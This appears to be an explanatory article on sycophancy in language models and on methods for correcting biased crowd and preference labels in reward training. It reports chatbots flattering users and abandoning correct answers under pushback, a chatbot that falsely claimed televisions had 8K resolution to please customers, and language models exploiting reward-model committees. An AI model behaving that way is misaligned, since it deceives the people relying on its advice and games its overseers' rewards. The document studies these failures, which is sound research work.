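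Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. The usual stages are pre-training on large amounts of text, fine-tuning on example answers, and training on preferences. The table gives the results of a test that counts how often a model validates the user, accepts a questionable premise or avoids giving direct guidance. The test includes requests for advice and posts from r/AmITheAsshole.

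| Model | After pre-training | After example answers | After preferences | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Almost all of the increase came from the example answers. Over three different tests, training on preferences raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. (This test counts avoiding direct guidance as sycophantic, whereas Cahyono and Subramanian's grading rewarded it, so a chatbot could do well on one by doing badly on the other.)

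People's approval may still have had an indirect influence. Commercial chatbots already trained on preferences wrote many of the example answers, and a small model that copies those answers could pick up a habit the chatbots learned from that training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test this. In the preference data, the winning answers showed more signs of sycophancy than the losing ones for all three models, but the previous training stage had 7 to 43 times as many examples.

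They also found that text in the Stanford collection of Reddit pairs was less sycophantic, judging by the internal activity it produced in the models, than both the example answers and the preference data used to train those models. This fits the idea that bystanders flatter less, but it doesn't show which comments voters preferred.

Studies disagree about when sycophancy appears partly because they measure different behaviour. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, gave 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions. Even models with only pre-training leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, and more so if a professor had suggested it. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models with further training gave up correct answers more often.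 In the Tülu family, this happened most after training on example answers, then less after training on preferences.

Yang and colleagues got a different result when simulated users pushed back on correct answers. Pre-trained models gave up those answers even more often than fine-tuned ones. The users made increasingly forceful arguments, some with citations, and the models answered in their own words, so the two experiments tested different kinds of pressure. Neither supports the simple account that human votes make an honest model flatter users. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose training data and intermediate versions are not public.

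Replacing voters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a judge that rewarded qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, and compared it with a model whose judge gave those qualities less weight. The first model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often. The researchers had picked qualities likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen qualities sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

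They found a larger effect when they changed the information the chatbot had about the user rather than its training. In 14 models, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. A chatbot that has a record of a user's enthusiasm for risky shares may therefore be more likely to approve of spending the house deposit on them, regardless of the votes used to train it.

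## Can the votes be counted differently so that the right answer wins?

Suppose two forum threads each ask whether to buy a company's shares or use a savings account, and the shares win both votes by 65 to 35. The first company is famous. If its shares had been the better choice, 90 per cent of readers would have voted for them. The second company is little known. If its shares had been the worse choice, only 40 per cent would have voted for them.

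| | Famous company | Little-known company |
|---|---|---|
| Vote for the shares if they are the better choice | 90% | 65% |
| Vote for the shares if they are the worse choice | 65% | 40% |
| Actual vote for the shares | 65% | 65% |
| Right answer | Savings account | Shares |

If two threads have the same vote totals but different right answers, a rule that uses only the totals must pick the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. Any correction therefore has to add information or an assumption. Correcting for exposure, for example, adds an estimate of how many people saw each answer.

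Asking voters how sure they are doesn't give enough information to identify the right answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) compare the questions of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). In their mathematical model, everyone reasons correctly from what they know. For both questions, two thirds of voters say yes and are 67 per cent sure, while the rest say no and are 83 per cent sure. The votes and confidence levels are the same even though the right answers differ. Prelec and colleagues prove more generally that even if an unlimited number of perfectly rational people report their exact confidence, their reports are compatible with any of the answers being right.

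### Giving reliable voters more weight

If the same people vote on many questions, their record might show whom to trust. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a way to estimate each voter's reliability without knowing any of the right answers. In simplified form, it has four steps:

1. Treat the majority's answer to each question as correct for now.
2. Estimate each voter's accuracy from how often they gave that answer.
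3. Count the votes again, giving more weight to voters with higher estimated accuracy.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new winners until nothing changes.

(The full method works with the probability that each answer is right, and it estimates a separate error rate for each possible answer.) With two answers, a voter whose accuracy is a gets the weight

ln(a / (1 − a))

which is 0 for someone who is right half the time, 1.4 at 80 per cent and 2.9 at 95 per cent. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that no other way of combining the votes is more accurate, provided that the accuracies are known and the voters' errors are independent.

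A shared mistake breaks the second condition and also distorts the estimated accuracies. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and 20 per cent of a large crowd are experts, who are right 95 per cent of the time on both ordinary and misleading questions. The others are right 80 per cent of the time on ordinary questions but only 30 per cent on misleading ones. On the misleading questions, the right answer gets 43 per cent of the vote and loses, so the method counts the experts' correct answers as errors. Overall, the experts agree with the majority 77 per cent of the time and the others 78 per cent, so the experts get slightly less weight than everyone else and the weighted count has the same winners as the first.

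The method does better if misleading questions are rare. If they made up only 2 in 100, the experts would agree with the majority 93 per cent of the time and the others 80 per cent. The experts' extra weight would then overturn the wrong majorities. Reliability weighting can therefore correct a shared mistake that affects few questions, if the people who avoid it also do better on the rest. But on an investing forum where optimism affects most of the votes, the readers who resist it would look unreliable.

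*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) makes a similar criticism of related models, which also look for a consensus. It quotes a description of one such model in which "people who are close to the crowd answer are more expert".

In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) applied this kind of weighting to reward learning. Their method, the Spectral Meta-Learner, calculates the weights from how strongly each pair of voters tends to agree. They tested it on 300 random crowds of 7, 11 or 15 simulated users, who compared clips of a simulated robot moving. Most of the users made errors 15 to 40 per cent of the time. The weighted labels were more accurate than majority labels in about 90 per cent of the crowds, usually by no more than 4 percentage points.

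Chhan and colleagues then trained robots on the labels from two of these crowds. Weighting had made one crowd's labels about 4 points more accurate, and the robots trained on those weighted labels performed better on all three tasks. It had made little difference to the other crowd's labels or to the robots trained on them.

In these simulations, the users' errors were independent and most users judged by the true goal, as weighting requires. In another simulation, 11 users wanted the robot to run forward and 4 wanted it to jump high. The weights separated the two groups, at least until the robot learned to satisfy both. On a forum, the method might pick out a minority of readers who keep preferring savings accounts. The weights wouldn't show whether those readers understood the risks better or just disliked risk more, and the method assumes that the larger group is right.

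### Asking voters to predict the vote

Prelec and colleagues proposed the surprisingly popular rule in a 2017 paper. Each voter picks an answer and also predicts what percentage of the others will pick it. The winner is the answer that gets a larger share of the votes than the voters predicted on average.

Suppose the 65 readers who chose the shares expect 85 per cent of readers to do the same, and the 35 who chose the savings account expect 71 per cent to choose the shares. The average prediction is 80 per cent for the shares, which leaves 20 per cent for the savings account. The savings account wins because it got 35 per cent of the votes, more than predicted.

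The two threads at the start show why this can work. Suppose readers know that the famous company's shares would get 90 per cent of the vote if they were the better choice and 65 per cent if they weren't, but don't know which is true. Their predictions will fall between 65 and 90, so the actual 65 is lower than predicted. For the little-known company, the predictions will fall between 40 and 65, so the actual 65 is higher than predicted. The rule therefore gets both threads right, even though the votes are the same.

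The general argument is short. Let s be the share of people who vote for the right answer, and t the share who would have voted for it if it had been wrong. A voter who thinks it is right with probability c should predict that its share of the vote will be

c · s + (1 − c) · t

Evidence for an answer is more common when the answer is right, so s is larger than t. A voter who isn't certain therefore predicts less than s, so the right answer gets more votes than voters predict on average.

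For two possible answers, Prelec and colleagues prove that the rule always works under these conditions:

- Once the right answer is fixed, each voter's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Voters know how common each kind of evidence would be if either answer were right, and they reason correctly from their own.
- They vote for the answer they think more likely.
- Some people vote for the wrong answer.
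- The crowd is so large that luck plays no part.

Real people don't reason this well, but some failures do little harm. If voters find the prediction too hard and say 50 per cent, the result moves towards an ordinary majority vote. McCoy and Prelec turned the idea into a statistical model that allows for errors in people's predictions. When the same people answer several questions, the model also estimates their expertise.

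Shared evidence is a bigger problem for advice. Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai's own prediction-based method, in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* (2021), requires most people's information to be nearly independent. They warn that this condition fails if everybody relies on the same few news sources. Readers of a relationship thread all rely on the poster's account. If it leaves out something important, their predictions can't supply it, and the theorem guarantees only the best answer given what voters know.

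With more than two answers, several can get more votes than people predicted, so the simple rule may not pick one winner. Prelec and colleagues give a longer formula for this case, which uses separate predictions from each answer's supporters. Small or mixed groups are also harder to handle. *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (2023) shows that some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in its setting even with predictions, and that predictions sometimes don't help at all.

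### How well the rule works in practice

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people had predicted a nearly even vote, so the rule could rarely overturn a majority.

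The artworks are the closest of these to investments. Most people assume that an unfamiliar work is cheap, because most works are. The average art professional had a 30 per cent chance of pricing a 100,000-dollar work above 30,000 dollars, but a majority did so only 10 per cent of the time. Under the rule, about a quarter of the votes was enough to classify a work as expensive, because people had predicted that few others would call it expensive.

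The choice of questions favoured the rule. Each question about capitals asked whether a state's largest city was its capital, which people naturally but wrongly assume of many states. For the general-knowledge test, the researchers deliberately included about as many questions that most people got wrong as questions that most got right. An ordinary set of questions would have fewer wrong majorities for the rule to correct and more correct ones for it to overturn by accident.

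Predicting the future is a harder test. In *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) asked people to forecast American football games, elections and basketball games. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts.

| Who made the forecasts | Average individual | Majority | Surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|
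| Football: all participants | 52.8 | 53.9 | 51.4 |
| Football: high scorers on a knowledge test | 54.9 | 59.0 | 60.2 |
| Elections: all participants | 60.8 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| Elections: self-rated experts | 68.2 | 77.3 | 71.8 |
| Elections: high scorers on a knowledge test | 67.0 | 79.6 | 82.7 |
| Basketball: mostly knowledgeable fans | 61.8 | 65.9 | 67.3 |

The rule narrowly beat the majority among people who had shown they knew the subject. It did worse among ordinary football forecasters and among people who merely considered themselves election experts. Counting a tie as half a correct forecast, the gains are small enough to be luck: 2.5 football games out of 216, 3.5 elections out of 110 and 6.5 basketball games out of 465. The basketball result is the most relevant to forum voting, because its participants came from two Reddit forums, one about basketball and one about sports betting,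 as well as from a university course.

Lee, Danileiko and Vi's *Corrigendum for "Testing the Ability of the Surprisingly Popular Method to Predict NFL Games"* corrects a coding error that had made an earlier football study seem more favourable to the rule. The rule's score falls from 174 correct games to 170 out of 256, slightly below the majority vote of the same self-rated experts. In one game, only 22 per cent of these experts picked the Cleveland Browns to beat the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the average prediction was that 20 per cent would. The rule picked the Browns because of that two-point difference, and the Steelers won. A small error in people's guesses about how others will vote can therefore make the rule overrule a large, correct majority.

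Chen and colleagues designed a method that works with more than two answers. Each person gives a probability for every answer and predicts the average probabilities that others will give. The method uses these predictions to estimate what the crowd's average would be if each answer were right, then picks the answer whose estimate is closest to the actual average. They tested it on 199 people who estimated which of four price ranges each of 20 NFTs (digital collectibles) fell into. Its answers were off by 1.25 ranges on average, compared with 1.50 for majority voting, and it also beat the surprisingly popular rule.

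But if the four ranges were equally common, picking one at random would also be off by 1.25 on average. So the better method improved the crowd's guesses but didn't make them useful. Participants may have known too little about NFT prices, and readers who vote on a share tip may have the same problem.

Voters can also cheat. Someone who wants the shares to win could predict that few others will choose them, which would make the shares look surprisingly popular. Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a scoring system from 2004, is meant to make honesty pay. It rewards accurate predictions and scores each answer by roughly

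ln(actual share / predicted share)

In the house-deposit example, a vote for the savings account earns ln(35/20), or 0.56, and a vote for the shares earns ln(65/80), or −0.21. In theory, people earn the most by answering honestly. Forum voters aren't paid, so a developer could use this system only in a separate paid survey.

### When the voters are language models

Developers can also have several language models vote on which answer in a pair is better. Models can cheaply answer the same thousands of questions, so Ai and colleagues measured how often the models agreed rather than asking them to predict each other's votes. If one model picks an answer, its past agreement with a second model gives the probability that the second will pick it too.

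The surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote with these probabilities as its predictions. In a simulation with two possible answers and four voters who were right 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time, the rule was right 79.9 per cent of the time and the majority 85.1 per cent. The mathematical analysis assumes that every model does at least as well as chance and that their errors are independent. Under these assumptions majorities are usually right, so a rule that discounts expected votes discards useful evidence.

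The researchers therefore reversed the rule. Their version calculates the expected votes as if each model had given a different answer, which in effect gives more weight to models that usually agree with the others. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time in the same simulation. They also estimated each model's accuracy from the pattern of agreement, and then applied the weights from the formula above. The table shows the results for four real models released in 2024, including GPT-4o.

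| Test | Majority | Reversed rule | Estimated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (preference pairs) | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% |
| ARMMAN (who will drop out of a health programme) | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% |
| MMLU questions where two or more models gave the same wrong answer | 17.2% | 18.7% | 24.8% |

The improvements on the three full tests are real but small, about half a point to 1.5 points. The last row shows the test that comes closest to a case where the models share a mistake. The estimated weights helped most there, but three quarters of the final answers were still wrong. Both methods favour models that agree with the rest, so they can't be expected to correct a mistake that most of the models make on most questions. Dawid and Skene's method has the same limitation with people.

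### Disagreement about values is a different problem

Social choice theory studies how to turn many people's rankings into one group decision. One of its rules is the Borda count, which ordinary reward models follow when given unlimited data. Copeland's rule picks the answer that wins the most head-to-head contests. The maximin rule picks the answer whose worst head-to-head result is better than any other answer's worst result.

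These rules can pick different winners. In the earlier example with cash at home as a third answer, the Borda count picks the savings account, although 65 of the 100 readers preferred the shares to it. Copeland's rule picks the shares, which beat each of the other answers 65 to 35. The maximin rule also picks the shares, because their worst result is 65 votes and the savings account's is 35.

If the readers agree about the odds and differ only in how much they mind risk, nobody has made a mistake. Choosing a rule then means deciding what counts as a fair compromise. There is a good argument for the Borda count here, since no reader ranks the savings account last and 35 rank the shares last.

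If the 65 readers misjudged the odds, their rankings reflect the mistake but contain nothing that would reveal it. The Borda count avoids the mistake only because of where people happened to rank cash. With two answers, all three rules pick whichever has more votes. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority voting is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one extra vote break a tie. A rule that overturns a 65-to-35 vote must therefore treat some voters or answers differently, or use something besides the votes.

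Predictions can also provide that extra information for rankings. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2026), in *SP-Rank*, collected 12,384 responses from 1,152 online workers, who ordered countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price. Most also predicted how others would answer. In one version, people ranked five items at a time and predicted the most common ranking, and the researchers combined the responses into a ranking of 36 items. The table scores the results against the true order, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

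| Rule | Votes only | Votes and predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| Copeland | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Maximin | 0.40 | 0.86 |

Even the worst rule with predictions did better than the best rule without them. However, these questions have a correct order, and some of the workers presumably knew part of it. Hosseini and colleagues suggest using the data to train reward models, but they tested only how well the methods recover rankings and describe voters' behaviour.

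### What forum data leaves out

Developers can't apply most of these methods to the forum votes they already have. Reddit shows a comment's net score but not who voted for it, so developers can't estimate how reliable each voter is. Chhan and colleagues note that purpose-made datasets typically don't identify who gave each label or include several people's labels for the same pair. Their own method requires every user to judge every pair, but forum readers vote only on what they happen to see.

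Forums don't ask voters for predictions either, and asking for them might not help while scores are visible. A reader who sees that the shares are ahead by 65 to 35 can give those figures as their prediction.

A developer could instead show the answers without their scores to a new group of people and ask each person for a vote and a prediction. With 100 people, the vote would have a standard error of nearly five percentage points. A 15-point gap between vote and prediction would be hard to explain by chance, but a two-point gap like the one in the Browns game could easily be chance. Discarding a pair with such a small gap would be safer than reversing its label.

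The survey would cost much more than collecting existing votes, and it would work best if some of the participants knew the subject. A developer who can find such people might do better to ask them directly which answer is right.

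## Which errors need information from outside the votes?

Suppose every reader of the house-deposit thread believes that a share price that has doubled will keep rising. They all vote for the shares and expect everyone else to do the same. No answer gets more votes than predicted, so the surprisingly popular rule can't reveal the mistake. To find it, a developer needs evidence from outside the votes, such as a record of how similar shares performed after doubling. Getting such evidence takes money or time, and some methods that seem to supply it mostly repeat the crowd's opinion.

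### Checking labels with other reward models

Reward models that others have already trained offer an easy way to check a label. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) used a committee of eight public reward models with high RewardBench scores to check Anthropic-HH, a dataset in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two chatbot answers. All eight models agreed with the human label on 37 per cent of pairs, only one to three agreed on 19 per cent, and none agreed on 7 per cent. In one pair where none agreed, a user had asked what to buy their dog for Christmas, and the label favoured an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that recommended a bed and toys.

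Three people then judged 160 of the pairs again. Where they and all eight models on the committee rejected a label, the researchers attributed 64 per cent of cases to plain labelling mistakes. In other cases, often both answers were bad or people had different standards. The researchers therefore flipped the labels that all eight models rejected, removed the pairs about harm whose labels only one to three models supported, and kept the rest. On 77 of 100 prompts, GPT-4o judged a model trained on the cleaned data to be at least as good as one trained on the original data.

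*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 cleaning methods on four datasets. On all four, the best average score came from removing every pair when most of a committee of six models disagreed with its label. Removing pairs generally worked better than flipping their labels. On one safety dataset, the average score was 6.32 without cleaning, 8.48 after removal and 3.18 after flipping. In another dataset, many of the rejected pairs had vague questions or bare greetings as prompts, so neither answer could be very good.

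Another reward model produced these scores, so the scores can't be used to detect a mistake that all the models share. Yeh and Li also point out that without known right answers, they couldn't count the bad labels they missed or the good ones they threw away.

Suppose 100 threads ask about a house deposit, and voters wrongly prefer shares to a savings account in 80 of them. If the committee learned from similar votes, it may prefer shares in all 100. Removing the 20 labels it disagrees with would then leave 80 pairs, all labelled wrongly, and flipping those 20 would make all 100 wrong.

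*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that groups of reward models are harder for a language model to exploit than single ones, but that some exploits still work because all the members make similar errors. Groups did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when only the last stage of training differed. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members share a bias, enlarging the group leads training towards the language model that best fits the biased average. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), several models judged another model's answers to school maths problems without knowing the correct answers. The model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judges' scores kept rising.

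A committee is therefore good for catching slips and useless questions, and it needs little besides computing time. It can correct a shared error only if its members have learned something the voters didn't know.

### Why large margins can preserve confident mistakes

Another cleaning method keeps only the pairs with a clear winner. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, trained a reward model on Anthropic-HH, measured the gap between its rewards for the two answers in each pair, and trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest gaps. They used these to train three language models. GPT-4 preferred the language models' answers to the dataset's own winning answers in 70, 90 and 75 per cent of cases, compared with 65, 80 and 64 per cent when the reward models had learned from all the data. The higher figures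 are the best from several cut-offs, and came from reward models trained on between 40 and 60 per cent of the pairs.

The mathematical case for the method concerns how well a single label represents people's preferences. Let p be the probability that someone judging the pair again would choose the same winner. Ordinary training treats each label as certain, as if p were 1. Lin and colleagues show that the resulting error contains the factor

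Var(p) + (1 − E(p))²

where E(p) is the average of p over the dataset and Var(p) is its variance. This factor is smallest when nearly everyone agrees about every pair. It is just as small when nearly everyone agrees on the wrong answer.

The gap isn't independent evidence either, because it comes from a model trained on the labels it is supposed to check. When GPT-4 judged 512 of the pairs repeatedly, it agreed with under half of the labels in the fifth with the smallest gaps and 83 per cent in the fifth with the largest, so it still disagreed with about one in six labels where the gaps were largest.

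Filtering by the vote itself has the same weakness. The table shows 1,000 invented questions, with crowds so large that chance doesn't affect the results. The developer keeps a pair only if the winner has at least twice as many votes as the loser, as ComPRed does.

| Type of question | Number | Vote for the right answer | Does the filter keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 500 | 90% | Yes |
| Close | 300 | 55% | No |
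| Misleading | 200 | 25% | Yes |

Before filtering, 800 of the 1,000 labels are right. Afterwards, 500 of the remaining 700 are right, so accuracy falls from 80 to 71 per cent. The filter would help if misleading questions usually produced close votes, but about three in four people answered Koriat's misleading questions wrongly, and a majority that large passes the filter.

### Pairs built from principles

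A developer can also construct pairs in which one answer is better for a known reason. *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering* (Rosset, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) combines pairs based on Stack Exchange votes with five other kinds of pair.

| Principle | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | The answer with more upvotes | Another answer to the same question |
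| Relevance | An answer to the question | An answer to a related question |
| Use of evidence | ChatGPT's answer with search results | ChatGPT's answer without them |
| Truthfulness | A sound answer | One that a language model has filled with believable falsehoods |
| Relevant evidence | An answer written from relevant passages | One written from irrelevant passages |
| Thoroughness | A combination of the two most upvoted answers | An answer with fewer upvotes than either |

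The researchers tested the resulting reward models on pairs of chatbot answers to 500 difficult research questions. A model trained only on upvotes agreed with the majority of human annotators on 38.3 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance. The model trained on all six kinds of pair agreed on 66.8 per cent, slightly more than GPT-4. The upvote-only model had learned from answers written by people, and the researchers think the different style of chatbots' text partly explains its low score, so the score doesn't mean that voters are usually wrong.

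Annotators often missed the falsehoods planted in the truthfulness pairs. They preferred ChatGPT's sound answers to the corrupted ones in 72 to 75 per cent of pairs, but preferred the top-voted human answer to a corrupted one in only 61 per cent. GPT-4 preferred the sound answer in 87 to 93 per cent. Fluent writing may have helped the corrupted answers, since annotators also tended to prefer ChatGPT's ordinary answers to the top human ones.

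Rosset and colleagues' rule was to drop any type of pair in which annotators chose the intended winner less than 70 per cent of the time. In the 61 per cent case, people failed to notice the errors, so the rule would discard labels that are probably right. A developer who builds pairs to correct human judgment shouldn't use the same judgment to decide which pairs to keep.

In the house-deposit thread, a language model could rewrite the advice to buy so that it falsely says the company's shares have never fallen. Training on such pairs would teach a reward model to mark down false claims. But someone can recommend the shares without saying anything false, and these pairs would do nothing about that. (The rewritten pairs that made some reward models less fond of jargon also fix only the feature they target.)

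For relationship advice, the developer could prefer answers that check whether the asker is safe and acknowledge that the partner's side is missing. This might correct the effect of one-sided stories, but the developer would be choosing the principles. The developer would also have to generate the text, check samples of it, and defend the principles to people who would have chosen others.

### Weighting people by their track record

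A weighting method that fails when it relies on consensus can work when it uses known answers. In the earlier example where one question in five was misleading, weighting people by agreement with the majority gave the experts slightly less weight than everyone else. If a developer instead tests everyone on similar questions with known answers, the experts score 95 per cent and the others 70. The same weighting formula then gives each expert a weight of 2.94 and everyone else 0.85. On a misleading question, the right answer now wins, because its share rises from 43 per cent of the votes to 60 per cent of the weighted vote. The test has to include misleading questions, because ordinary ones alone would miss most of the difference between the experts and everyone else.

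Scoring people by consensus can also change how they vote. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied a rule that Community Notes introduced in September 2022. Under this rule, new contributors have to earn the right to write notes by rating other people's, and they gain or lose points depending on whether their ratings match the final outcome. After the change, the share of raters on the minority side of the main division of opinion fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings and how well a note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

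The researchers interpret this as conformity, although it could partly mean that people became fairer. Elon Musk also bought the site that October, so other changes may have contributed. Long-standing raters shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that new people joining doesn't explain the whole shift.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to people whose ratings a model can predict from the note and from each person's habits and viewpoint. Someone who consistently disagrees with the majority can keep their influence. The method predicted new ratings better than the system in use, but a method can predict ratings well without identifying the truth. If everyone overrates a note, the model treats the excess as part of the note's helpfulness, and no one is given less weight for it.

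Investment returns provide a real track record, but luck hides small average losses for a long time. A developer would probably learn more by pooling thousands of similar tips and grading the type of advice instead of the adviser. Relationship advisers rarely have any record to grade.

### Learning from consequences

When a program can check an answer, by running tests on code or comparing a maths answer with the known solution, the developer can use the result instead of the vote. For code, the developer has to write tests that cover what voters overlook. The Stack Overflow code that trusts every server would pass a test of whether it connects, but it would fail one in which an impostor presents a false certificate.

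Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences that are missing from votes on advice. In their shopping experiments, a language model played the customers and chose the better of two chatbot services only after learning how the purchases had turned out. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training on each of three tasks, which were shopping, restaurant recommendations and course advice.

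As chatbots were trained longer on immediate feedback, simulated customers became more satisfied while their purchases got worse. One chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had the required 8K resolution. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and the quality of purchases.

In the test with 200 people, the researchers also scored each person's choice. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1. More expensive suitable products scored between 0 and 1. People advised by the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. People advised by the other chatbot averaged 0.43.

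Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulation can remove the incentive to deceive. The chatbot can't change the simulated outcome by raising a customer's hopes. They are right about deception, but a simulation can still reward bad advice. If the model that simulates the share price reproduces the forum's optimism, the simulated shares will usually keep rising, and even an honest chatbot will learn to recommend them. The shopping simulation avoided this problem because it had a table of every product's true features. A simulated investor would need returns drawn from historical prices.

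Even accurate outcomes can produce the wrong label if the developer reduces them to wins and losses. Suppose that in two years out of three, shares like the ones in answer A turn a deposit of 10,000 dollars into 12,500, and in the third year into 5,000. The average result is 10,000, while the savings account reliably turns the same deposit into 10,400. But the shares win two comparisons out of three, so a reward model that fits the labels exactly scores them higher by ln 2, or 0.69. With even starting odds and a penalty weight of 0.1, the language model would recommend the shares about 1,000 times as often as the savings account. The developer should instead base the label on a score over many cases that includes the size of the losses and what they would mean for the asker.

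Relationships are harder to simulate, because the simulation would start from one partner's account and fill in the rest with assumptions. Liang and colleagues caution that situations with many stages and complicated causes will need more elaborate methods than theirs. A follow-up survey could ask people months later whether they would take the same advice again, but those who answered might not be typical.

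### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes brings in no outside facts, but it uses something that vote totals leave out, namely how each rater has voted on other notes. Raters call a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or unhelpful (0). The system, which *Birdwatch* (2022) first described under the programme's original name, predicts the rating that person u gives to note n as

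μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings and iᵤ is how generous the person is. The viewpoints of the person and the note are fᵤ and fₙ, and their product is positive when they are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The last term, iₙ, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and generosity can't explain. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that a note appears in public only if iₙ is at least 0.40, fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and some other conditions are met.

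A simplified example shows how the system can publish the less popular of two notes. Suppose that μ + iᵤ is 0.3 for everyone, and that 90 per cent of raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 10 per cent a viewpoint of −1. Both sides give the first note an average of 0.8. The larger side gives the second note 1.0 and the smaller side gives it 0.2, so its average is 0.92. The formula fits the first note with iₙ = 0.5 and fₙ = 0, and the second with iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = 0.4. The system publishes the first note, although the second has the higher average.

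The real system also adds penalties that pull the estimates towards zero, and the penalty on iₙ is five times the one on viewpoints. Laprevotte calculates that this is like starting each note with about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. The first note in the example would need 36 ratings to reach 0.40. The penalties protect against flukes and small organised groups, but they slow publication. X publishes only 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

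The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but limited. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98 per cent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate, and *Community Notes* (2025) describes emerging evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some domains. A quarter of approved health notes failed the GPT-4.1 check, but this doesn't contradict the accuracy findings because the check tested how the notes used their sources.

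The system looks for agreement between people on opposite sides of a single division. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) explains that X uses only one dimension for viewpoint to avoid fitting noise, and expects to add more as the data grow. A mistake that both sides make passes easily. For example, if the main division on an investing forum is about politics, members on both sides may be equally too optimistic about shares.

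The method would be more useful if it could separate habitual optimists from pessimists, or people who usually advise leaving a partner from those who usually advise staying. If both kinds of adviser recommended an exit plan to the woman whose husband timed her shopping, their agreement would be stronger evidence for that advice than a majority from one side. A developer would need individual voting histories, which Reddit doesn't reveal, and would get no label for many disputed questions, including some where one side was right.

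### Where each method fits

The entries in this table are judgments based on the evidence so far, and the right choice in a particular case will depend on who votes and what they know.

| Method | Main cost | Investing | Relationship advice | Checkable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of reward models | Computing time | Weak if the models share the optimism | Weak if they share the voters' habits | Useful if they know the subject |
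| Large margins only | Lost data | Risky after a price rise | Risky with familiar stories | Reduces random error but keeps misconceptions |
| Pairs from principles | Writing and checking pairs | Catches false claims, not bad risks | Can reward attention to safety and missing facts | Strong against falsehoods |
| Track records | Questions with known answers | Possible but slow | Rarely possible | Strong |
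| Outcomes | Time, tests or a simulation | Strong over many cases | Usually unavailable | Strong if the test is complete |
| Agreement across viewpoints | Individual voting histories | Helps if optimists and pessimists both vote | Helps in clear cases | Promising for factual notes |

### Experts make mistakes too

Several of these methods rely on experts to write the principles, grade the answers or design the simulation. Experts can be wrong, and their mistakes can be systematic. The dermatologists who diagnosed Reddit users' photographs often disagreed with one another, and Stack Overflow's most reputable users wrote many insecure answers. Experts also have their own values. A financial adviser may care more about avoiding losses than the asker does, and a counsellor may believe that couples should usually try therapy before separating. Replacing voters with experts could therefore replace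 one group's bias with another's, and the experts' bias would carry more authority.

Experts only need to do better than the crowd on the questions where the crowd fails, and a developer can often test whether they do. When questions have checkable answers, the developer can test experts on a sample with known solutions. On investing, experts can estimate the chance that a type of share will lose half its value within a year, and the developer can check such estimates against historical prices. Experts who fail these tests deserve no extra weight, whatever their qualifications. Adding more experts won't help if they all make the same mistake.

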